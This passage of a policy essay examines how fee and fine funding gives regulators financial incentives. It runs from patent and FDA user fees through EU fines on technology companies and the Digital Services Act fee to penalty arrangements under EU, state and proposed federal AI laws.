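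This is a good argument, but de Rassenfosse and Jaffe did not test it on grants made since 2011. Frakes and Wasserman had also anticipated it and replied that changing fees can take years. The latest fee increase supports them. It came from a review that began in fiscal 2021, according to the final rule, *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (USPTO, 2024), which the office did not publish until November 2024. An office that needs cash sooner can still collect an issue fee soon after it approves an application.

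De Rassenfosse and Jaffe also doubt that managers' worries about money could reach the examiners, who must by law grant a patent unless the application fails a specific requirement. Frakes and Wasserman had suggested that managers might instruct examiners in a particular field, or that examiners might fear losing overtime, but they tested neither idea. Even without instructions, a shortage of money could lead to more grants if it left examiners less time for each application, because they would find fewer grounds for refusal. That could explain a general increase in grants, but not why large companies gained more than small ones.

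Collecting fees late has advantages. Inventors often don't know what an invention is worth when they apply, and they can stop paying if it turns out to be worth little. The patent then lapses and anyone can use the invention. In Senate testimony, Wasserman proposed keeping renewal fees for this reason, but no longer using the income to fund the office, and abolishing the issue fee. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that money held in a special fund could help small inventors pay higher examination fees.

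A smaller change could make the bias worse in a bad year. If the office raised examination fees and cut the later fees, it would run short less often. But each grant would bring in less, so if the office still ran short, it would have to grant more extra patents to fill the same gap.

### Paying for a decision, whatever it is

Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines under a law that Congress passed in 1992. In fiscal 2025, a company owed about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Companies also paid about $404,000 a year for each approved product. The FDA gains little extra money from approving another drug, because a formula in the law determines how much the fees should raise in total, and the agency sets the annual fee by dividing most of that amount among the approved products. Another approval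 therefore lowers the fee for each product.

The companies wanted faster decisions in return, and the FDA agreed to deadlines. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA had used the fees to hire more reviewers, which probably explains much of the improvement.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The same report found that safety problems later led to the withdrawal of about 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs that later left the market to the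 fees, they estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years.

The deadlines may have done some damage, though. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2012 that FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA staff had disputed the data in an earlier study by Carpenter. If the finding is right, removing the reward for approval was not enough, because the agency still had to meet the payers' demand for speed. Reviewers could meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence, but a rushed reviewer may miss a danger.

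### Agencies that don't need an annual vote

DeMuth and Greve (2016) argue in *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* that Congress loses control over agencies that can spend their fees without an annual vote. In November 2014, opponents of President Obama's immigration policy announced that they would block it through the immigration agency's budget. A few days later they discovered that application fees funded the agency. The $985 fee for a green card, which gives an immigrant permanent residence, also helped pay for asylum cases and other work that brought in no money.

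DeMuth and Greve object even more to charges unrelated to any service to the payer. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, charges them to subsidise service for schools, poor households and rural areas. It raised the rate from 15.7% of certain revenues to 17.4% in less than a year, without a vote in Congress. The board that oversees company auditors gets most of its budget from the companies whose accounts those auditors check, not from the auditors. In both cases, payers can't avoid the charge by declining a service, and they have no direct say over its size.

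The opposite view is that a regulator needs some protection from the people who control its budget. Legislators who lack the votes to repeal a law can instead underfund the agency that enforces it, which voters are less likely to notice. An industry that dislikes a regulator can lobby for the same cuts. Fee income makes it harder to underfund an agency and helps the agency keep up with its workload. Frakes and Wasserman preferred new patent fees to tax funding partly because they feared that Congress would not give the office enough money.

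Congress had this protection in mind when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal limit, which DeMuth and Greve describe as a way to protect it from a later president or Congress. This worked less well in 2025, when the bureau's acting director declined to request its next payment and Congress then cut the limit by nearly half. Independent funding can keep a regulator running when legislators fail to act, but it can't protect one from its own leaders or from a majority willing to change the law.

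Fees can also make an agency depend on the industry that pays them. The law on drug fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the companies before Congress renews it. Without the fees, the agency could lose many of its reviewers. Slower reviews would hurt the companies too, so they can't easily threaten to let the law lapse, but each renewal gives them a chance to ask for changes.

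### Designing the fee

What triggers a fee matters most. If the Patent Office had charged applicants the full $3,600 cost of each examination in 2011, it could have covered its examination costs without granting a single patent. A law that charged AI developers only for the models a regulator approved would give the regulator the same financial incentive to approve them. A fee on every application avoids this, but it can keep out people who have good ideas and little money, so they may need a subsidy from another source.

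It also matters who sets the fees. An agency that can't change its fees may try to cover a budget shortfall by approving more applications. One that can charge whatever it likes has little reason to control its costs, because applicants can't go to another regulator. The current patent rule is a sensible compromise, since the office sets each fee but the total has to match its costs. The European Union similarly ties its fee on large online platforms to the cost of supervising them.

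Costs and income rarely match exactly, so lawmakers also have to decide what happens to a surplus. When Congress took the Patent Office's surplus, the bias towards profitable patents weakened, but the office had less money for examination. The FDA can keep some drug fees in reserve, but must lower its fees if the reserve would exceed 14 weeks of operating costs. That reserve is enough to cover a few months of low fee income, and any larger surplus goes back to the companies through lower fees instead of funding a bigger agency.

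## European fines on technology companies

Some American critics say that Europe fines American technology companies to raise money. Who receives the money from a fine depends on the law. National regulators enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and their fines stay in the country that imposed them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces competition law and, against the largest companies, two newer laws. Its fines go into the EU budget. One of these newer laws, the Digital Markets Act, restricts how a few dominant platforms treat their rivals and users. The other, the Digital Services Act, makes very large platforms and search engines deal with risks such as illegal content.

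The fines can be very large because the maximum is a share of the company's worldwide revenue. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists the maximum for a first offence under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who fines the largest technology companies | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | 10% | Mainly the Commission | EU budget |
| Digital Markets Act | 10% | The Commission | EU budget |
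| Digital Services Act | 6% | The Commission | EU budget |
| GDPR | 4% | National regulators | Depends on the country |

### Who keeps data-protection fines

The GDPR doesn't say who should receive the fines, so each country decides. The Irish and French data protection regulators keep none of the fines they collect, which go to the state. Italy's data protection code reserves half of each year's fines for its regulator's inspections, public information and work on applying the GDPR. Under Portugal's 2019 data protection law, the regulator keeps 40% and the state gets the rest.

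The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a narrower arrangement. Since 2022 its regulator has been able to keep up to £7.5 million a year from penalties, but only to cover litigation costs that it has agreed with the government in advance and that outside auditors check. For example, if it collects a £10 million fine after spending £2 million defending it in court, it can keep £2 million, and it would keep no more if the fine were larger. This resembles the refunds that British speed camera partnerships used to receive, and it reduces the financial risk to a small regulator of a long court case against a rich company.

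Regulators that keep a share of their fines don't appear to impose more in total. Ireland has imposed far more in GDPR fines than any other country, and France has fined technology companies much more heavily than Italy or Portugal. In September 2025, for example, the CNIL fined Google €325 million and the online retailer Shein €150 million under French rules on advertising cookies.

But these totals mostly reflect where companies are based. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters is usually in charge, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. Portugal's regulator rarely gets to fine a large technology company, whatever share of the fines it keeps. Italy has issued many more fines than Ireland, though smaller ones. This could reflect a revenue motive, but Italy also has about eleven times as many people and far more local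 businesses to supervise.

A fair test would compare how a regulator treats similar local companies before and after its country changes the sharing rule, much as the Indiana study compared cities with and without courts. There doesn't seem to be a study like that, so it's unclear whether European regulators fine companies more when they keep the money.

### Ireland's reluctance to fine Meta

In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States, where it was open to surveillance by intelligence agencies. *The EU's Fine Regime Is a Costly Policy Problem*, a May 2026 critique from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports that the regulator had at first opposed a fine on the grounds that Meta had acted in good faith and used data-transfer mechanisms that the EU had approved. The foundation is a Washington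 think tank with funding from technology companies. Regulators in Austria, France, Germany and Spain objected to the Irish regulator's position, and the European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, then ordered Ireland to impose a fine.

Meta appealed the fine, and any money it pays goes to the Irish state. A revenue motive can't easily explain the fine, because Ireland's regulator argued against it and the four regulators that demanded it stood to gain nothing for themselves or their governments.

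Ireland, by contrast, may have a financial reason to prefer a lenient regulator to an occasional fine, because American technology companies pay it a great deal of corporation tax and employ many people there. This may not have influenced the Irish regulator, which is independent and gave a legal reason for its position. But where a regulator's country hosts the company, too little enforcement seems a bigger danger than too much.

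### How the Commission's fines enter the EU budget

*Don't Let Harmful EU Tech Regulations Spread Across the Globe*, an opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes fines under the Digital Markets Act as going directly to the European Commission. The Commission collects the fines but can't decide alone how to spend them, because national governments and the European Parliament set the EU budget.

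The EU decides its spending first and then calculates how much member states must pay. In the 2024 budget, fines, taxes on staff salaries and similar items cover a minor part of the total, and contributions from member states cover the rest (European Union, 2024). In an earlier EU budget, one of these contributions is called the "balancing resource". Suppose the budget allows €190 billion of spending and all other income is €40 billion, so member states owe €150 billion. If the Commission then collects a €1 billion fine, they owe €149 billion and the EU still spends €190 billion.

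The largest fine the Commission has ever imposed entered the EU's budget in 2026. The Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 for using its Android phone software to restrict competition. A lower court cut the fine to €4.1 billion in 2022, and the EU's top court upheld that amount in July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*. With interest, Google paid €4.6 billion, more than 2% of the EU's budget for the year, as Skai.gr's *ΕΕ-Google* (2026) reports.

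A Commission official said that an amended budget would lower national contributions by the amount Google had paid (김, 2026, *EU, 구글이 낸 8조원 과징금 수령⋯올해 예산의 2% 규모*). Germany, which supplies about a quarter of the EU budget, could save around €1 billion, or roughly 0.2% of its annual federal spending. Governments apparently did not take the saving for granted, because two months later France's Europe minister was still arguing that Google's fines should reduce what member states pay (Stanciuc, 2026, *France says Google fines should cut what EU countries pay into*).

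Google's payment arrived eight years after the decision, by which time Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, had left office. Such delays are normal. Gregersen (2026), in *Bliver EU’s milliardbøder til techgiganterne nogensinde betalt?*, asked the Commission about four fines on technology companies. The companies had paid two, and courts had not yet upheld the other two. One of the paid fines, €2.42 billion imposed on Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, became final only in September 2024. By contrast, an American mayor who presses the police for more tickets can expect the money in time for the next budget.

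A fine can also cost the EU money. Companies sometimes pay provisionally while they appeal, and if a court cancels or reduces the fine, the Commission has to return the money with interest. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, describes a proposal to deal with claims that might have cost €85 million in 2022 and 2023. Under the rules at the time, that money would have come mainly from the EU's administrative budget. The administration therefore risked losing money on a fine without gaining any if the court upheld it.

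### Fines that top up programmes

Since 2021 the EU has linked some of its spending to fines. Two years after it receives revenue from competition and merger fines, it gives an equal amount, minus the United Kingdom's share, to specific programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges. The Commission runs these programmes, so the link might seem to give it a reason to want more fines.

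The details largely remove that reason. *Council Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2093* (Council of the European Union, 2020) fixed the total for 2022–2027 at €11 billion, with a minimum of €1.5 billion and a maximum of €2 billion for each year up to 2026. All these amounts are in 2018 prices. The table shows how the original regulation, before its 2024 amendment, would work at three levels of fine revenue.

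| Fine revenue each year, 2020–2024 | Top-up each year, 2022–2026 | Left for 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €1.5 billion | €3.5 billion | €11 billion |
| €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion | €2 billion | €11 billion |
| €5 billion | €2 billion | €1 billion | €11 billion |

The programmes get €11 billion whether the Commission collects large fines or none, so larger fines only bring some of the money forward. Fines under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act don't count towards the top-ups. Google's Android payment came too late to count, because the last top-up, in 2027, depends on revenue from 2025. If it had arrived earlier, it would still have lowered national contributions without adding to the programmes' total.

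### Disproportionate fines and the revenue charge

ITIF reports that the EU imposed more than €6 billion in penalties on large technology companies in two years. Even if all of these penalties survived appeal and went to the EU budget, they would provide about €3 billion a year, or 1.6% of a budget of roughly €190 billion. That is a larger share than the American federal government gets from fines, but far smaller than the 23% of general revenue that Ferguson expected from its court in 2015.

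ITIF's main complaint is that the fines are disproportionate, which could be true even if nobody imposed them to raise money. Its leading example is the Meta fine, which goes to Ireland, not the EU. The fine was about 1.1% of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2022. ITIF calculates that it was 5.3% of Meta's revenue in the EU, and 7.5% of what Facebook alone earned there. To get these figures, ITIF took Meta's European revenue of $26.7 billion and subtracted the United Kingdom's part, which it estimated from the country's share of Facebook's European users. Meta's figure for Europe also includes some other countries outside the EU, such as Turkey, so the true percentages are probably a little higher.

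These percentages measure how much the fine hurt Meta, but they don't show that it was too large. By Becker's rule, that depends on how much harm the violation did and how likely Meta was to be caught, and ITIF estimates neither. Heather's point is more troubling for the regulators, because they have no duty to quantify the harm and so can't easily show that a fine is the right size either.

Basing the maximum fine on worldwide revenue exposes global companies more than local ones. Suppose two companies each earn €20 billion in the EU, but one has worldwide revenue of €100 billion and the other €25 billion. If the limit is 10%, the first can be fined up to €10 billion and the second only up to €2.5 billion for the same conduct in Europe. The usual defence is that a company with large profits elsewhere could ignore a fine based on its local sales. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about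 how such companies respond to fines.

Under its 2006 guidelines for competition cases, the Commission starts calculating a fine from the company's European sales affected by the violation, and worldwide revenue only sets the upper limit. ITIF's claim that the EU calculates its penalties from worldwide revenue is therefore misleading for some of the largest penalties.

ITIF says that Chinese companies attract much less attention from European regulators. But in 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu €550 million and €200 million, and Google €890 million, according to Gregersen. The two Chinese platforms account for 46% of the three fines combined. Nearly half of the companies that the Commission has designated for stricter supervision under the Digital Services Act are not American, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). In 2016 and 2017,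 the Commission also fined a group of mostly European truck makers about €3.8 billion for colluding on prices.

The Digital Markets Act is a better example for the critics. ITIF's *The EU's Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026) argues that the Act's revenue thresholds single out a handful of platforms, almost all American, and that the Commission can fine them without showing harm to consumers. Five of the seven companies the Commission had designated by 2024 were American. Legislators may have wanted to spare European rivals, or they may have written rules for dominant platforms and found that most of them were American, and the list of companies is consistent with either explanation. If the aim was to protect European companies, that would be a serious distortion, but the money from the fines would have little to do with it.

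The Commission usually says in antitrust announcements that fines are not earmarked and that they reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. The programme top-ups make the first claim slightly inaccurate, but the budget rules support the second. National governments therefore gain from fines, and they choose the commissioners, so they could press the Commission for revenue. That pressure would have to be strong to outweigh the harm from a dispute with the United States.

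Those costs were clear when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the EU already faced new American tariffs. Digital Journal's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) reports that President Trump threatened more tariffs and a trade investigation a day after the fine. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If sales stayed at that level, each extra percentage point of tariff would cost about €5.3 billion a year, about six times the fine, though American buyers would bear part of it. If the Commission had cared mainly about money, it would have had a good reason to drop the case.

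Governments that want revenue from technology companies can also tax them, which is more direct. France has pushed for a tax on American digital companies to help fund the EU budget that starts in 2028, but Germany and others have resisted, according to Skai.gr. A tax would raise money every year, while fines are irregular and take years to get through the courts. Commission officials may still enjoy announcing a record fine, as officials at American agencies seem to.

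### The Digital Services Act fee

The Commission does keep one payment from technology companies, the annual fee that very large platforms and search engines owe for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. The law reserves this money for supervision. The platforms and search engines that owe the fee are generally those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the fee is calculated. The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the amount among the services, adjusting for each service's number of users and how much of the year the rules applied to it. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year. If that limit reduces one company's fee, the others make up the difference.

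Suppose supervision will cost €60 million and the formula assigns €30 million to company A, €20 million to B and €10 million to C. If B made a loss, it pays nothing. A and C split B's €20 million in proportion to their own fees, so A pays €45 million and C pays €15 million, if both are profitable enough to stay under the limit. A's fee rises by half even though its platform needs no more supervision. Meta has complained about this reallocation. It expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is close to 0.05% of its 2022 profit, so Meta may itself have been at the limit.

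The fee doesn't reward the Commission for finding violations. The Commission could try to expand its staff at the companies' expense, but it can't keep fee money it doesn't spend. In 2025 it spent €42.6 million on the supervision that the fee covers, less than the €58.2 million it had estimated, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says the surplus of €15.7 million will count towards the costs of 2027, which should lower the fees for that year.

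The Commission charged €54.8 million in fees in 2025 to pay for supervising platforms in 2026. It also imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act that year, €120 million on the social network X. The fine was more than twice the total fees, but the Commission can't use it to hire more supervisors.

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, partly over how the Commission counted users. Companies had used different methods, and some kept their data confidential, so the Commission relied on estimates from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every company, but held that it should have set out that method in a delegated act instead of attaching it to each company's bill. A delegated act is a type of secondary legislation that requires consultation with national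 experts and gives governments and the European Parliament a chance to object.

An agency that can quietly change how it counts users can also change who pays. The court cancelled the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but temporarily kept them in effect, because it had found no error in the duty to pay and an immediate refund could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission has up to 12 months after the judgments become final to correct the method and issue new decisions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The judges did not decide whether the outside estimates were fair (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

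The Commission appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The appeal delayed the start of the 12 months. By March 2026 there were eleven court cases over the fees, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the German retailer Zalando. Some of the newer cases dispute the use of a whole group's profits to set the limit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). Every company nevertheless paid its 2025 fee on time.

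Supervision under the Digital Markets Act has no such income, and the Commission has said it has no plans for a similar fee, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. The work is funded from the EU's ordinary budget, where it has to compete with other spending.

Peers reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so ChatGPT's owner, OpenAI, now falls under the fee rules. OpenAI lost money in 2025, so unless the courts change the profit-based limit on fees, its first fee will probably be zero, and the profitable platforms will pay for supervising ChatGPT.

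## Who receives the penalties under AI laws

AI laws have produced too few penalties for anyone to test whether regulators enforce the laws to raise money. The laws can only show who would gain from the penalties. The table covers the EU's AI Act, three American state laws and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that has since changed. Where a law names no recipient for its penalties, the table gives the usual default if there is a clear one.

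| Law | Who investigates and who decides | Maximum penalty | Who gets the money | What pays for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most AI systems | National authorities, or courts in some countries | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue | Each country decides | Mostly national budgets |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | EU budget | EU budget |
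| California's SB 53 | The attorney general sues and a court decides | $1 million per violation | None named; general fund by default | State budget |
| New York's RAISE Act, safety duties | The attorney general sues and a court decides | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None named | Fee on large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, registration | An office in the Department of Financial Services does both | $1,000 a day plus an amount equal to the unpaid fee | None named | Fee on large developers |
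| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Federal and participating state attorneys general enforce the reporting rules | $1 million per violation per day | Treasury by default in federal cases | Congress by default |
| California's data-broker law | The state privacy agency does both | $200 a day, for each request if the broker ignores deletion requests | The agency's registry fund | State budget, registration fees and penalties |

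Only the last of these clearly lets a regulator spend the penalties it imposes, which gives it a direct incentive to collect them. When the money goes to a state, national or EU budget, the incentive is only indirect. Developers owe New York's fee whether or not the state's AI office finds violations, so the fee doesn't reward the office for finding them.

### Two kinds of European fine

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The amended Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

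National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a banned practice, they can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other violations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. For small companies, the limit is always the lower of the two figures.

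The act leaves each country to decide who receives these fines, as the EU's data protection law does, so some AI regulators could have a direct incentive to impose fines while others have none. Italy, for example, has put its national cybersecurity agency in charge of much AI supervision. That agency's founding law already lists penalties under some cybersecurity rules among its sources of income, though this doesn't mean it will also keep AI fines.

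The act does specify who receives one minor group of fines, those on EU institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned use of AI. The money goes into the EU's general budget, so the EU in effect pays itself.

The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Under the EU's budget rules, the money would reduce what member states pay, as the Commission's other fines on technology companies do, so the AI Office would gain nothing directly.

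The AI Office also has no supervision fee to fund it, unlike the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, so it has to compete for money with everything else in the EU budget. That seems more likely to cause too little enforcement than too much, especially if investigating a new model takes expensive staff and computers.

The July 2026 amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed putting the office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Moving cases from national authorities to the Commission weakens any one government's interest in a large fine. If a German authority imposes a €100 million fine and the money goes to the German treasury, Germany gains the full amount. If the Commission imposes the same fine, Germany saves only about €25 million, because it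 supplies roughly a quarter of the EU budget. A country that supplies 1% saves €1 million.

Europe has had little time to enforce any of this. National authorities have been able to fine companies for banned practices since August 2025, but Orrick reports that the amendments delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act Omnibus Political Agreement* (2026). It doesn't seem to have done so yet, which is unsurprising because its first fine under the Digital Services Act came more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying.

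### California's small penalties

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement and breaking the company's own plan, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. These can reach $1 million per violation.

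SB 53 doesn't assign its penalties to a particular fund. Under California's general rules, money in the state treasury belongs to the general fund unless a law assigns it elsewhere. The state spends more than $200 billion a year from that fund. The largest penalty for one violation would cover less than three minutes of that spending, so a governor who needed money would have no reason to seek it through these penalties.

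California has much more to gain from taxing AI companies and their employees than from penalties. An employee who makes $10 million on a developer's shares owes the state roughly $1.3 million in income tax, which is more than the maximum SB 53 penalty. If money influences enforcement at all, it may lead to leniency, as it might in Ireland with Meta. But the attorney general is an elected official who doesn't run the state's budget, and a well-known case against an AI company could help him more politically than the penalty would help the state financially.

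The attorney general may also be able to use a law with larger penalties. A false statement about a model's safety could break both SB 53 and California's unfair competition law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 10,000 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The state's enforcers would benefit more directly from the unfair competition penalties, which pay for consumer protection work.

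American police seem to have made a similar choice when federal forfeiture law let them keep more than state law did. But an attorney general who chose the unfair competition law would also have a good reason unrelated to budgets, because a $1 million penalty is unlikely to deter a company with billions in revenue. The choice alone would therefore be weak evidence of a budgetary motive.

It is too early to look for a pattern in California's cases. The state's recent suit against OpenAI has not produced a penalty.

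### New York's fee on developers

New York's RAISE Act has similar safety rules but a different way of paying for supervision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

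The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office receives reports of safety incidents, writes rules and, from 2028, publishes an annual report. It can pass an incident report to the attorney general, who can then sue. The officials most likely to discover a violation therefore don't bring the main penalty cases, and the act doesn't give them a share of what the attorney general wins.

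The office gets its money from large developers, which the act defines as those with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may build, release or run a frontier model in New York only if they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs.

Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and eight developers pay equal shares of $1 million. The office collects $8 million whether it finds ten violations or none. It doesn't gain by registering a ninth developer either, because that would only reduce each share to about $889,000. The lower share gives the developers who already pay a reason to report a rival that should have registered.

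The act says that developers pay "pro rata", meaning in proportion, but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the department used revenue, a company with half of the group's revenue would pay $4 million of the $8 million. The act, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, doesn't cap a company's fee at a share of its profit, so an unprofitable developer may still have to pay. An office that can charge all its direct and indirect costs to a few rich companies has little reason to economise, but the legislature can restrain it through the state budget, which covers the department's spending.

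The fee also gives the office some protection from a legislature that wants to save money, because cutting the office's budget would save money for developers rather than taxpayers. But developers would have a reason to lobby for the cut, and because so few of them pay the fee, they could organise more easily than the thousands of companies that pay patent fees.

The office can impose one penalty by itself. After a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file its disclosure or correct false information, plus an amount equal to any fee the developer owes. The act doesn't say who keeps the daily penalty. That matters because the office would both accuse the developer and decide the case, unlike the agency in *Marshall v. Jerrico*. The amount is small, though. A developer that refused to file for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, under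 5% of the budget in the example above.

The department has collected far larger sums from banks. In 2014 it obtained $2.24 billion from BNP Paribas for violating American sanctions, and the state later spent much of its bank settlement money on infrastructure. A governor would notice a payment that large even if the department kept none of it. Raising as much under the RAISE Act would take almost 750 repeat violations, each with the maximum $3 million penalty.

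Nobody has paid a penalty under the RAISE Act, because the law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

### The federal bills

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating advanced AI and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unless the final law made an exception, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act would send federal penalties to the Treasury, so the regulator would not benefit directly.

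The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have imposed a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency and reporting rules. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the US attorney general could enforce these penalties, as could any state attorney general who opted in to receive companies' reports. Violating an emergency order to suspend or limit a model could cost a company up to $10 million and lead to criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

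State enforcement could bring back a direct incentive that the federal default avoids. It's unclear from Trahan's summary whether a state would keep what its attorney general won. If it did, state rules on sharing the money would matter. Ohio's attorney general, for example, could put up to 11% of a civil recovery into the office's own fund under the rule that Lemos and Minzner describe. A 30-day violation could bring the state $30 million, of which up to $3.3 million could go to the fund.

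A daily penalty also gives an enforcer that keeps the money a reason to wait. Suppose a state discovers a missing safety report on the tenth day, and the company would publish it as soon as anyone complained. Acting at once would bring in up to $10 million, while waiting another month would bring in up to $40 million, but the public would be better off getting the report sooner. An enforcer that kept none of the money would have less reason to delay, though a larger penalty might still bring it good publicity.

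Congress also has to decide how to pay for the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill created its main official, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, in one line of the definitions. That official would have had 180 days to write the required regulations. A new office with a heavy workload and little money could end up like the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2007, which fined almost nobody. Letting the office keep its penalties would not help at the start, because it would need the money long before it won a case.

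The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have private companies do some of the checking, which creates a different financial incentive. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and allow them to pay for the work. The auditor couldn't have a financial interest in the developer, but it may want to be hired again the next year. That gives it a reason to be lenient, like a patent office that earns more from approvals.

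For the largest developers, the bill adds checks by independent verification organisations that the government licenses. These organisations must disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This threat gives it a strong reason to be careful, but only if the government discovers the failure. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so the problem with paid auditors may arise before Congress acts.

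Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Any application fee would matter at least as much as the fines, because a fee owed only on approval would give whoever collects it a financial reason to approve, as happens at the Patent Office.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors released an outline on November 19, 2026, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies instead of leaving the tests to private organisations, so the people testing a model would not depend on its developer for their next contract.

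The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Compensation for those people wouldn't increase any regulator's budget. Other provisions work through orders, such as limits on how fast a model's capabilities may grow. A regulator that relied on penalties for its budget might neglect such orders, though a company that ignored one could still face a penalty.

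### A regulator that can spend its fines

California's data-broker law is the clearest example of a direct incentive, and unlike most of the AI laws, it has already led to fines. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who aren't their customers. They must register with the California Privacy Protection Agency every year, and a 2025 law requires them to disclose whether they have recently sold data to developers of generative AI or shared it with them. The data-broker law regulates data rather than AI models, but an AI regulator could have the same financial arrangement.

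Registration fees and penalties go into the Data Brokers' Registry Fund. The agency can use the fund to pay for the registry, a website where people can ask brokers to delete their data, and enforcement of the law. The legislature has to approve the spending first, so a fine doesn't automatically give the agency more money. But more fines can pay for more investigators, who can bring more cases.

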